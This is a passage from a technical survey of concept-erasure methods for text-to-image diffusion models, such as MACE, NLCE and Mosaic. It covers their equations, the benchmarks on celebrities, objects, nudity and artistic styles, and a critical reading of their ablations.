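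MACE therefore changes how the model handles the surrounding words before it changes how the model handles the concept's name. For each target, Lu and colleagues take prompts that contain the name, some of them written by GPT-4, and pair each with a copy that replaces the name with another concept. In their illustration, "airplane" becomes "sky". In the experiments, a celebrity's name becomes "a person" and an artist's name becomes "art".

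Let $e_i^f$ be the vector of a neighbouring word in the original prompt, and $e_i^g$ the vector of the same word in the copy. The refined key matrix $W_K'$ solves

$$\min_{W_K'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W_K'e_i^f-W_Ke_i^g\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m}\lVert W_K'e_i^p-W_Ke_i^p\rVert^2$$

The vectors $e_i^p$ in the second sum represent knowledge to preserve and come from COCO captions by default. MACE updates the value matrix in the same way. This loss has the same form as UCE's but uses different vectors, so the same closed-form solution applies.

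MACE differs from UCE in what goes into the loss. UCE gives "airplane" the keys and values of something else. In "an airplane above the clouds", MACE instead gives "clouds" the key that it would have in "a sky above the clouds". Words before the concept's name have identical vectors in the two prompts, because CLIP's encoder passes information only forward. Their terms in the loss help keep the matrix close to its original values, while the terms for tokens after the name change it.

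Lu and colleagues leave the name's own key out of the list to protect other concepts that share part of the name. The protection is incomplete because the name's vector overlaps with the edited ones, so its key will also change slightly.

The preservation term varies with the kind of target. COCO captions mention many cats, dogs and airplanes, so preserving them would protect objects that MACE is supposed to erase. For objects, Lu and colleagues therefore use TIME's plain penalty $\lVert W_K'-W_K\rVert^2$ instead. For celebrities and artists, they keep the COCO term and add another, weighted by $\lambda_3$, for a list of names to protect. Their values of $\lambda_1$ for objects range from 0.1 for "truck" to 1,000 for "airplane", "cat" and "ship". They use 0.0001 for celebrities and artists and 0.0000007 for explicit content. They give no rule for choosing these values.

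### One LoRA per concept, trained inside a mask

After this step the name itself can still produce the concept. MACE deals with it by training a LoRA for each target. A LoRA leaves the existing matrix as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat W_K=W_K'+\Delta W_K,\qquad \Delta W_K=BD$$

All reported experiments use rank 1, so $B$ is a single column and $D$ a single row. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's highest-resolution layers, where the key matrix has 320 × 768 numbers, training adjusts 1,088 numbers instead of 245,760. For every input $x$, the LoRA multiplies the vector $B$ by the number $Dx$ and adds the result to the output. A closed-form edit of a single vector has the same form, but its two vectors are calculated with a formula instead of learned through training.

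To prepare the training data, Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures of the target with the original model. Grounded-SAM, a tool that finds a named object in an image and outlines it, turns each picture into a mask $M$ with ones on the object and zeros elsewhere. As in Forget-Me-Not, training then collects the cross-attention maps of the target's tokens, here from the refined U-Net. The loss is

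$$\min\ \sum_{i\in S}\sum_l\lVert A_{t,l}^{i}\odot M\rVert_F^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of target tokens, $A_{t,l}^i$ is the map of token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies the map and the mask position by position. The norm sums the squares of the resulting values. Each LoRA gets 50 gradient steps, or 120 in the nudity experiment.

Without the mask, this would be Forget-Me-Not's loss. Suppose "Musk" has a weight of 0.84 at a position on his face and 0.30 at a position in the sky behind him. Forget-Me-Not's loss counts 0.71 for the face and 0.09 for the sky, and training lowers both. MACE's loss counts only the face. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, the other nine tenths contribute nothing to the gradient. The name's attention to the background might have a harmless effect, such as setting the lighting, and MACE's loss no longer rewards suppressing it.

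The edit can also affect areas outside the mask, because the key matrix acts on the text and receives no information about image positions. If training changes the key of "Musk" so that positions on the face attend to it less, any other position with a similar query will also attend to it less. The mask determines which positions count during training, but the background is unaffected only to the extent that its queries differ from those on the object. A mask excludes little when the concept is an artistic style, which usually covers the whole picture.

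### Sparing the early denoising steps

Lu and colleagues also train on only part of the denoising process, in which the step number $t$ counts down towards zero. When the prompt asks for a portrait of Bill Clinton, the first steps produce a vague outline that could become almost anyone. After a turning point, the face becomes that of one particular man, and the remaining steps fill in the details. Lu and colleagues call this turning point spontaneous symmetry breaking, following a 2023 paper by Raya and Ambrogioni.

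A portrait of Bill Murray passes through much the same early stage. If training changes the model's predictions there in order to get rid of Clinton, it also disturbs the path to Murray and every other Bill. A change after the turning point can affect the path to Clinton alone. MACE therefore doesn't draw the training step $t$ uniformly, but from the density

$$\xi(t)=\frac1Z\Big(\sigma\big(\gamma(t-t_1)\big)-\sigma\big(\gamma(t-t_2)\big)\Big)$$

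where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, $Z$ makes the total equal to 1, and $t_1=200$, $t_2=400$ and $\gamma=0.05$. The density is nearly flat in the middle of this interval. It falls to half its peak at 200 and 400, and to less than 1% of it at 100 and 500. About 86% of the draws land between 200 and 400, which corresponds roughly to rounds 30 to 40 of a 50-round generation. Lu and colleagues call this concept-focal importance sampling.

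Like the mask, the restriction applies only during training, and the finished model uses the edited matrices in all 50 rounds. The early rounds stay intact only if their queries differ enough from those of later rounds that the new keys have little effect on them. Lu and colleagues report that the sampling helps most when many targets share names with people the model should keep. The gain is small when there are only a few targets or their names don't overlap with those of people to be kept.

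### Combining a hundred LoRAs

Erasing 100 celebrities produces 100 LoRAs for every key and value matrix. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum,

$$\hat W_K=W_K'+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i\,\Delta W_{K,i},\qquad \sum_i\omega_i=1$$

The LoRAs interfere with each other because each one acts on every input, including the names that the others are meant to handle. The two-dimensional example from the closed-form edit shows the effect. Start from the identity matrix and take two targets, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which should both map to (0, 1). One LoRA does this exactly for the first target, and another does it exactly for the second. With both added at full strength, (1, 0) maps to (−0.64, 1.32) instead of (0, 1). With weights of one half, it maps to (0.18, 0.66), which is also wrong.

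MACE instead treats each LoRA's output on its own concept as the correct answer, and looks for one matrix that gives all these answers at once:

$$\min_{W_K^*}\ \sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big\lVert W_K^*e_{ij}-(W_K'+\Delta W_{K,i})\,e_{ij}\big\rVert^2+\lambda_2\sum_{j}\lVert W_K^*e_j^p-W_Ke_j^p\rVert^2$$

The $e_{ij}$ are the text vectors for concept $i$. How LoRA $i$ would treat any other concept doesn't appear in the loss, so it can no longer interfere. The second sum again preserves the original model's responses, and the solution again has a closed form. In the toy example without that second sum, the matrix

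$$W^*=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

sends both targets to (0, 1), up to rounding. With 100 names and a preservation term no matrix will satisfy every demand exactly, and the least-squares solution spreads the error among them. *Mosaic* (2026) applies the same fusion rule to a diffusion transformer in order to compare MACE with newer methods.

### Erasing single objects

Lu and colleagues compared MACE with six other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Forget-Me-Not, UCE and ESD-u, which appeared earlier. ESD-x is the version of ESD that fine-tunes the cross-attention layers. Concept Ablation (AC) trains the model to draw a chosen broader concept in place of the target. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD-M) leaves the weights unchanged and steers each generation away from unwanted content.

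The object tests used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each method produced ten models, one per erased class. Every model generated 200 pictures of the erased object, 200 for each of three synonyms ("aircraft", "plane" and "jet" for "airplane"), and 200 for each of the nine other classes. CLIP then classified the pictures, and the table gives the percentage it assigned to the class in the prompt, averaged over the ten erasures. The last column is the harmonic mean of three success rates, which is low if any of them is low.

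| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Other objects | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 | – |
| AC | 98.34 | 83.38 | 98.56 | 3.63 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96 | 82.56 | 96.73 | 6.13 |
| SLD-M | 84.14 | 67.35 | 98.54 | 26.32 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 31.61 | 97.32 | 76.91 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 | 83.69 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 | 85.48 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 | 92.61 |

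MACE improves on UCE most for synonyms, as one would expect if the words around the name matter. It scores about one point lower than UCE on the other objects. MACE's lead over UCE varies widely around the average. It is large for airplanes, automobiles and trucks but less than a quarter of a point for birds and deer, and UCE is slightly ahead for cats. Half of the pictures UCE produced from synonyms for "truck" still showed trucks, compared with 9% of MACE's.

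The settings also favour MACE somewhat. Lu and colleagues ran the other methods with their developers' recommended configurations, but used six different values of $\lambda_1$ for MACE across the ten classes. This probably matters most for Forget-Me-Not, which needs tuning for each concept. It barely erases these objects with the recommended settings, but might do better with careful tuning.

CIFAR-10 classes have no obvious broader category, so Lu and colleagues picked generic scenes at random as the replacement concepts. "Airplane" became "ground", "cat" became "forest" and "dog" became "sky".

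### Erasing up to 100 celebrities

The celebrity experiment is the main test of scale. Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face classifier, reliably recognises in portraits generated by Stable Diffusion. They split the group into 100 people to erase and 100 to keep, then erased 1, 5, 10 or all 100 of the first group. Each model generated images of every person from five prompts, such as "a sketch of [name]" and "an oil painting of [name]". The researchers also had each model generate images for 30,000 COCO captions to check general quality.

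After MACE erased all 100 people, the detector recognised them in 4.31% of pictures, down from 96.48% in the original model. For the people MACE was meant to keep, the recognition rate fell from 93.88% to 84.56%. Bill Murray remained recognisable although Bill Clinton was among those erased.

Forget-Me-Not, AC and SLD-M preserved the celebrities meant to be kept, mostly because they erased little of those meant to be removed. UCE erased more, but its specificity and general image quality dropped quickly beyond ten celebrities. Both versions of ESD erased the celebrities but also damaged faces in general. With ESD, a prompt for an erased person often produced no person at all, while MACE usually still produced a face.

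The 100 people to keep were also the names that Lu and colleagues gave MACE to protect, so the 84.56% measures how well that protection works. It doesn't show what happens to a celebrity who was neither erased nor protected, and the earlier toy example suggests that distortion can move to such unlisted concepts. The general measures on COCO captions would hardly reveal this, since few of those captions name anyone.

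Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the harmonic mean declines as the number of erased concepts rises from 10 to 100, and that this could become a limit when erasing thousands.

### Nudity and artistic styles

For explicit content, MACE erased the phrases "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", replacing them with "a person wearing clothes". The edited models then generated a picture for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The exposed body parts in these pictures were detected and counted with NudeNet.

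For styles, Lu and colleagues sampled 200 artists whom Stable Diffusion can imitate, again with 100 to erase and 100 to keep, and generated 25 pictures for each. They measured the CLIP-Score between each picture and its prompt. A good erasure lowers this for the erased artists and leaves it alone for the others. The table puts the two experiments together:

| Method | Body parts detected | CLIP-Score on COCO after erasing nudity | CLIP-Score, erased artists | CLIP-Score, kept artists | FID after erasing artists |
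|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 743 | 31.34 | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 |
| AC | 838 | 31.37 | 29.26 | 28.54 | 14.08 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 424 | 30.39 | 29.63 | 28.90 | 13.99 |
| ESD-x | 315 | 30.69 | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 |
| SLD-M | 212 | 30.90 | 28.49 | 27.89 | 17.95 |
| UCE | 182 | 30.85 | 21.31 | 25.70 | 77.72 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 30.21 | 19.66 | 19.55 | 17.07 |
| MACE | 111 | 29.41 | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 |

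MACE has the fewest detections at 111, slightly fewer than ESD-u. These totals include feet, armpits and bellies, and 39 of MACE's detections are feet. If we count only breasts, genitalia and buttocks, MACE has 36 detections, ESD-u 42, UCE 62 and the unedited model 362. MACE has seven detections of male genitalia, the same number as the unedited model. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers retrained on filtered data, has 586 detections in total.

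MACE's drawback is its CLIP-Score on everyday captions, which is the lowest of all methods and almost two points below the original model's. Lu and colleagues consider such changes acceptable within a reasonable range, and they note that MACE's FID of 13.42 is better than the original model's 14.04. Both results could occur if the pictures still look like photographs but follow their captions less closely.

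For artistic styles, MACE has the largest gap between the scores for kept and erased artists, at 5.99 points compared with 4.39 for UCE. ESD-u lowers the scores for both groups by about the same amount, so it seems to have removed much of the model's ability to imitate any artist. Forget-Me-Not's scores are identical to the unedited model's.

UCE's FID of 77.72 shows severe damage to ordinary pictures, and its CLIP-Score on COCO fell to 19.17. That score was still 30.08 when Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists in their own tests, but they protected 900 other artists, whereas this comparison protected only 100. MACE received the same 100 names, but its preservation term also covers many COCO captions. Much of its advantage over UCE at this scale may therefore come from preserving more text rather than from masks or LoRAs. Testing UCE with the same COCO vectors would settle this, but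 the comparison doesn't include that test.

### What the ablations show about the mask

Lu and colleagues removed parts of MACE in the hardest setting, the erasure of 100 celebrities. "All steps" means that training drew $t$ uniformly:

| Version | Erased people recognised (%) | Kept people recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
| Closed-form refinement only | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
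| Refinement, LoRAs on all steps, weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| Refinement, LoRAs on all steps, closed-form fusion | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
| Full MACE | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

The weighted sum erased the targets almost completely, but it also erased most of the other celebrities. A likely explanation is that LoRAs trained on different celebrities push all names in much the same direction, so their average still suppresses any famous name, even though weights that add up to 1 dilute each of the 100 LoRAs. The closed-form fusion nearly doubles the recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept. Moving the training to later steps then improves both columns and adds almost 20 points to the harmonic mean.

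Every version in the ablation uses the mask, so the ablation doesn't measure how much the mask helps. Lu and colleagues warn in their code's instructions that results might suffer if the masks are imprecise or missing, but they give no figures. The ablation also has no version that keeps the LoRAs but drops the closed-form refinement, which would have tested how much the words around the name matter at this scale.

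Lu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in a further ablation, where they trained LoRAs on the key matrices alone and on the value matrices alone. With keys only, the harmonic mean was 83.77. With values only, just 38.65% of the people the model was meant to keep were still recognisable after 50 steps. The loss may explain the damage, because a layer's attention map doesn't depend on that layer's value matrix. Changing values can therefore lower the loss only by altering the image features that later layers use.

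When they cut the value-only training to a single step, the detector recognised 15.39% of the erased people and 82.37% of the others, for a harmonic mean of 83.48. One step at their learning rate of 0.0001 can hardly change a matrix, so this version must be close to MACE without any attention training. Its harmonic mean is still within about six points of the full method's. It also does better on both the erased people and the others than the version with LoRAs trained on all steps.

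That result is hard to reconcile with the 67.79% for refinement alone. Lu and colleagues note that the refinement loses erasing power when its settings favour preservation, so the version in the table probably used such settings. If that is right, solving the two least-squares problems produces most of MACE's effect. The masks, the attention loss and the choice of steps would together account for the last six points, and how much of that comes from the masks is unknown.

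The ablations don't vary the layers either. A mask shows where the concept appears in a picture but doesn't identify the parameters that put it there. Every version of MACE edits key and value matrices throughout the cross-attention layers, a choice Lu and colleagues made in advance, so their results can't show whether editing fewer matrices would have been enough.

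## Attention-based localisation in newer methods and transformer generators

MACE uses its image masks only during training, so the finished edit acts on every part of every picture. Several later methods locate the concept's region while the model generates each picture and intervene only there. Most of them leave the generator's original weights unchanged, so they are less like parameter edits than MACE is.

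### Concept Replacer: a second network finds the region

In *Concept Replacer*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use a second copy of Stable Diffusion's U-Net to locate the target concept. The copy takes the partly denoised latent and a short prompt naming the target, and outputs a mask. They train it by fine-tuning the key and value matrices of its self-attention and cross-attention layers on one or ten images with the target outlined.

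The mask combines maps from different layers. Cross-attention maps smaller than 32 × 32 separate concepts better by meaning, while larger maps contain more detail. Zhang, Xie and colleagues average each group and combine the two as

$$A_{\text{cross}}=A_{\text{low}}+A_{\text{low}}\cdot A_{\text{high}}$$

The fine map therefore adds detail only where the coarse map is nonzero, and the result is 0 everywhere else. For example, a position with 0.8 in the coarse map and 0.5 in the fine map gets 1.2. Multiplying the result by the averaged self-attention maps then spreads the response to related positions.

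Inside the mask $M$, the generator reads a replacement prompt instead of the user's prompt. Each cross-attention layer computes

$$Z=M\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_R^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V_R+(1-M)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_P^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V_P$$

where $K_R$ and $V_R$ come from the replacement prompt, and $K_P$ and $V_P$ from the user's prompt. He and colleagues had confined words to a box that the user draws, and here the localiser draws the region itself. It runs at three early steps, numbered 766, 726 and 666 on a scale that counts down from 1,000. If it finds nothing, generation continues as usual. Otherwise the replacement begins at step 666, by which time the layout has settled. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced Brad Pitt with Leonardo DiCaprio before step 900, much more of the picture changed.

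This method changes activations during generation and adds a localiser network, but it doesn't edit the generator's weights. Anyone who has downloaded the model can therefore leave out the localiser as easily as an output filter.

To test the localiser, Zhang, Xie and colleagues used it to outline parts of faces, such as hair and eyes, in real photographs. The average intersection over union was 78.1% after training on ten examples and 70.2% after one. SLiMe, which tunes word vectors for the same task, scored 75.7% and 69.6%. This test used finished photographs, but an eraser has to locate nudity in a latent that is still very noisy. On the I2P prompts, Zhang, Xie and colleagues report a larger reduction in every type of exposed body part than with SLD, ESD or Stable Diffusion 2.1. They didn't compare the method with UCE or MACE.

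The results on COCO captions suggest that the localiser sometimes reacts to harmless content. These captions contain no nudity, so the localiser should find nothing and the pictures should stay the same. But the CLIP-Score falls from 31.32 to 30.67, and the FID rises from 14.50 to 15.15. Different settings for the two sets of pictures could also explain these changes.

### GLoCE: gated modules inside the U-Net

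*Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) avoids the second U-Net. Its method, GLoCE, inserts small modules into the generator, each made of low-rank matrices and a gate. A few generated images are enough to set all the modules' parameters without gradient training.

A module works on image features rather than the prompt's token vectors. It removes the main directions that the target's features share and maps the remainder into the feature space of a related concept. The gate controls at which image positions the module applies this change. Lee and colleagues show examples in which the gates open on the target's region in several layers and at several denoising steps.

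GLoCE adds parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Unlike an ordinary LoRA, its modules can't be added to a weight matrix and saved as a single new matrix, because the gate's output depends on the image.

### Protecting the target's neighbours

Restricting an edit to one region doesn't protect similar concepts in other pictures. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that erasing one dog breed with GLoCE also made the model worse at drawing other breeds. Their own method, NLCE, has three stages and needs no training.

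The first stage changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Let $P_F$ be the matrix that extracts the part of a vector along the target's main directions, and $P_N$ the corresponding matrix for related concepts. NLCE multiplies each key and value matrix by

$$P=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_NP_F$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The second term removes the target's directions, and the third restores whatever part of them the neighbours also use. NLCE finds the neighbours automatically by searching a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for concrete, well-known things that resemble the target.

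The two-dimensional example from the closed-form edit shows the drawback of this. The target is (1, 0), its neighbour is (0.8, 0.6) and $\beta=1$. With $\gamma=0$, the target disappears and the neighbour shrinks to (0, 0.6). With $\gamma=0.5$, the neighbour moves to about (0.26, 0.79), which is closer to its original direction, but the target becomes (0.32, 0.24), which is the original neighbour scaled by 0.4.

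In the second stage, the U-Net runs twice at every denoising step. The first run collects the attention maps of all tokens whose vectors still have a large component along the target's directions. These can include words around the name, which MACE corrects with its own closed-form edit. NLCE sums the maps into a gate $G$ and, in the second run, multiplies these tokens' attention by $1-G$. If "Musk" is the only such token, a weight of 0.84 on his face falls to 0.13, while a weight of 0.30 in the sky falls only to 0.21. Because this multiplication happens after the softmax, the lost weight doesn't move to other tokens, whereas it does in Forget-Me-Not.

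The third stage sets the image features to zero wherever the gate exceeds a threshold.

Only the first stage of NLCE changes weights, and this change need not be permanent. When there are several target concepts, NLCE activates only the projections for those it detects in the prompt. The other two stages alter activations during generation. They matter most when the target is a person. When Shi and colleagues used the first stage alone, celebrities' identities still leaked into the images.

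*Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (LACE, NeurIPS 2025) is probably an earlier version of NLCE. Its abstract describes the same three stages: a projection, an attention gate and a clean-up of gated features.

Shi and colleagues tested NLCE against nine other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept, and the second is the same percentage for concepts the model should keep. The Elon Musk prompts asked for him and another celebrity in the same picture.

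| Method | Camellia (other flowers) | Ten dog breeds (other breeds) | Elon Musk (his companion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 32.0 / 58.2 | 3.6 / 10.2 | 2.0 / 56.7 |
| MACE | 4.0 / 54.2 | 0.4 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 70.7 |
| GLoCE | 92.0 / 78.6 | 78.0 / 78.3 | 0.7 / 95.3 |
| NLCE | 12.0 / 84.2 | 26.8 / 91.9 | 0.0 / 93.3 |

GLoCE and NLCE both do much better than UCE and MACE on pictures of two people, which is the strongest evidence here for acting on a region. But GLoCE hardly erases the flower or the dogs, and with NLCE the erased breeds are still recognisable in more than a quarter of their pictures.

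The figures for single flowers and breeds are rough. The percentages for erased classes are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 pictures per class, so one picture can move a score by four points. MACE's result for ten breeds is suspiciously bad. Its CLIP-Score falls from 34.99 to 21.67, so the edited model can barely follow these prompts. Lu and colleagues used very different preservation settings for different kinds of concept, and the setting in this test may not have suited dog breeds.

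Shi and colleagues acknowledge that NLCE can leave some nudity in place at balanced settings. They left styles out of their test of the separate stages because a style has no particular region.

### What replaces the cross-attention map in a transformer

All these methods were built for the U-Net, and *GEM* (2026) notes that erasure research has struggled to keep up with the move to transformers. Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt-α and SANA, still have separate cross-attention layers, so each token has a map in the same form as in the U-Net.

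FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) instead process text and image tokens in one joint attention operation, which *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes for SD3. Every token attends to both text and image tokens. The attention weights from image tokens to text tokens replace the cross-attention map. For example, the map for "Gogh" consists of each image token's weight on that word, arranged by the token's position in the image.

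The weights in such a map must be interpreted more carefully, because the softmax now divides a total of 1 among both text and image tokens. In the earlier example, scores of 0, 1 and 3 gave "Gogh" a weight of 0.84. If the same position also attends to four image tokens with a score of 2 each, the weight of "Gogh" drops to 0.38, although its own score hasn't changed.

Joint attention also weakens the case for editing key and value matrices, because a prompt's keys and values no longer stay the same at every denoising step. In FLUX, the text tokens take in information from the image in each block, so by the tenth block the vector for "Gogh" depends on the noisy image, and a closed-form edit has no single input vector to work with.

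*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that in FLUX and SD3.5, edits like UCE change the projection layers through which the text first enters the transformer. This may be because the image hasn't yet influenced the text at that point.

### EraseAnything: suppressing attention in FLUX

Gao and colleagues (2024) present *EraseAnything* as the first erasure method built for these transformers. It trains a LoRA and, like Forget-Me-Not, penalises attention to the target's tokens.

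FLUX and SD3 use flow matching, which means that they predict a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity $v$ points from the clean latent towards the noise, and the sampler follows it in the opposite direction to turn noise into a picture. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), the erasure part of EraseAnything's training has two terms, one adapted from ESD and one for attention. *Mosaic* follows this approach for its own LoRAs and gives the loss as

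$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb E\,\big\lVert v_{\text{new}}(c)-\big[v(\varnothing)-\eta\,(v(c)-v(\varnothing))\big]\big\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert F\rVert$$

Here $v_{\text{new}}$ is the edited model's velocity, $v$ the original model's, $c$ the target's prompt, $\varnothing$ an empty prompt and $F$ the attention to the target's tokens. The first term reverses the prompt's effect. If the original velocity in one cell is 0.1 without a prompt and 0.2 with the target's name, then at $\eta=1$ the edited model should predict 0, so the name now pushes the picture away from the concept. This term also gives the model a definite output to match, which Forget-Me-Not's original loss did not.

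Training alternates this step with one that protects other concepts. The second step includes a contrastive loss that compares attention features. In *Mosaic*'s version, the loss makes a synonym's features less similar to the target's and more similar to those of three unrelated concepts.

Gao and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results across a range of tasks, but *Mosaic* trained LoRAs in much the same way and had mixed success on FLUX. It applied them to the query and key matrices of the text branch, in the blocks where text and image tokens have separate weights. With one LoRA active at a time, the success rate averaged 91% for ten cartoon and game characters but only 58% for ten objects and animals. Individual rates included 100% for Luigi, 47% for Mickey Mouse and 16% for a wolf.

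The attention term needs only the positions of the target's tokens, as in Forget-Me-Not. This training does not search for the blocks that matter most to the concept.

### Mosaic: blending the outputs of several models

*Mosaic* is about pictures that contain several targets, such as Mario next to a polar bear. Its benchmark, CoME-Bench, has about 28,000 prompts with two or three targets each, and includes only prompts for which FLUX.1-dev draws all the targets. After erasure, a vision-language model judges whether the targets are gone and counts doubtful cases as erased.

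When Ko, Kim and Lee compared Mosaic with MACE, they used only MACE's last stage, the closed-form fusion of several LoRAs. They left out the correction of surrounding words, the image masks and the focus on later denoising steps. They used generic prompts such as "an image of a dog" to preserve other concepts.

The adaptation solves every layer's least-squares problem using the text vectors as they enter the transformer. But joint attention mixes image information into those vectors at each block, so deeper layers receive different ones. The fused matrices therefore fit inputs that those layers don't get. This makes the comparison a test of one step taken from MACE, not of the whole method.

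Mosaic itself doesn't merge the LoRAs. At each step, it runs the original model and a separate erased model for each target. It then measures how much each erased model changes the velocity at every position:

$$D^{(i)}=\lVert v_{\text{base}}-v^{(i)}\rVert$$

Large differences between the erased model's velocity and the original model's mark the region of target $i$. Suppose that at one position the Mario LoRA changes the velocity by 0.6 and the polar bear LoRA by 0.2. Their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, and Mosaic scales each LoRA's mask by its share before applying a threshold. It then uses the corresponding erased model's velocity inside each region and the original model's everywhere else. Mosaic computes these masks from model outputs rather than attention weights, although the LoRAs were trained to suppress attention.

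The table gives the percentage of successful erasures. For EraseAnything, the Mosaic team averaged the targets' LoRAs.

| Targets in the picture | EraseAnything | Adapted MACE | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 4.0 | 29.2 | 55.2 |
| One character, one object | 2.9 | 20.9 | 34.2 |
| Two objects | 1.3 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Three characters | 2.6 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Two characters, one object | 1.0 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
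| One character, two objects | 0.5 | 15.2 | 13.7 |
| Three objects | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

Mosaic has a clear lead with two targets but almost none with three, and the adapted MACE is slightly ahead in two settings. However, MACE's fusion does more damage to the rest of the scene, preserving 70% to 82% of the other things the prompts asked for, compared with 89% to 93% for Mosaic.

Averaging the LoRAs nearly cancelled the erasure, although a weighted sum had erased too strongly when Lu and colleagues applied it to celebrities. The LoRAs for Mario and a polar bear probably have much less in common than those for two celebrities, so averaging leaves each of them at about half strength.

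*Mosaic* also measured how well its regions match outlines from a segmentation tool. The overlap is usually high in the early and middle steps, but it varies widely even for the same target. Like NLCE's later stages, the method doesn't suit artistic styles. It also needs about two and a half times the usual computation, and it erases a concept only while someone runs the original and erased models together.

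DVE, another approach for flow models, works without training or a map of the image. As *FlowErase-OPD* summarises it, DVE calculates the difference between the velocities for the target concept and a replacement concept. During generation, it corrects the velocity for the user's prompt only when that velocity points in the target's direction.

### Searching for the blocks that carry a concept

Locating a concept in an image reveals little about which weights to edit. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) instead use attention to rank the transformer's blocks. They worked with PixArt-α (28 blocks), SANA (10 blocks) and FLUX (57 blocks).

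Their score takes in the token's value vector as well as its attention weight. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, they calculate

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_h \mathrm{attn}_{i,j}^h\,v_j^h\,W_o^h\Big\rVert$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $v_j^h$ is the token's value vector and $W_o^h$ is the head's output matrix. They average the score of the target's tokens over all image positions and over many prompts and random seeds, then pick the $K$ blocks with the highest scores.

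To check the selection, they generate the picture again with a neutral prompt in those blocks. The chosen blocks receive "a character walking through a desert", while all others still receive "The Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, they change the input to the cross-attention layers. FLUX needs two parallel runs, one for each prompt, and in the chosen blocks the text vectors from the neutral run replace those from the original run. If Batman disappears, those blocks were necessary for drawing him.

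The important blocks differ between models and concepts. SANA concentrates most knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spreads it more widely, though some blocks repeatedly rank highly. In FLUX, swapping the prompt in just two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but knowledge of animals was spread across more blocks. The *Mosaic* LoRAs also had trouble with animals such as wolves and foxes, but nobody has tested whether the two findings are related.

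The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. Changing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso usually took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed ones. Their evidence is weak, since they gave GPT-4o the grouped lists of artists and asked it to look for a pattern.

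They also compared the ranking with a direct search in PixArt-α, which tried all 28 runs of six neighbouring blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best run lowered the CLIP similarity to the style by 0.0232, and the six blocks chosen by attention lowered it by 0.0194. On a separate measure of style, the drops were 0.0812 and 0.0700. The blocks chosen by attention therefore achieved about 85% of the best run's effect with a small fraction of the computation. Another set of six blocks could do better still, because the search tried only contiguous sets and there are 376,740 ways to choose six blocks out of 28.

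To erase an artist's style, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only the five top-ranked blocks of PixArt-α. They generated pictures from a neutral prompt such as "a painting" and trained the model to produce them when the prompt named the artist. They did this for the 30 artists whom the model imitates best, and did not try it on FLUX.

Tuning five blocks removed the styles about as well as tuning all 28. It also did less harm to other artists and to general image quality, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Some of that benefit may come from changing fewer weights. Comparing it with tuning five randomly chosen blocks would show how much the ranking contributes.

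The choice of five blocks also doesn't follow from the search, which ranks the blocks but doesn't determine how many to edit. Zarei and colleagues list this as a limitation. Since a style like Van Gogh's needed about twelve blocks in the swap test, an edit may be able to remove a style without reaching every block that helps produce it.

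## Causal tracing by corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

Zarei and colleagues used attention to choose the important blocks, then intervened to check the choice. Causal tracing uses intervention to find the important layers in the first place. The experimenter corrupts the concept's name in the prompt, restores the activation of a single layer, and measures how much of the concept comes back.

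### From a drug trial to a language model

Causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues illustrate it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) with Judea Pearl's 2001 example. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

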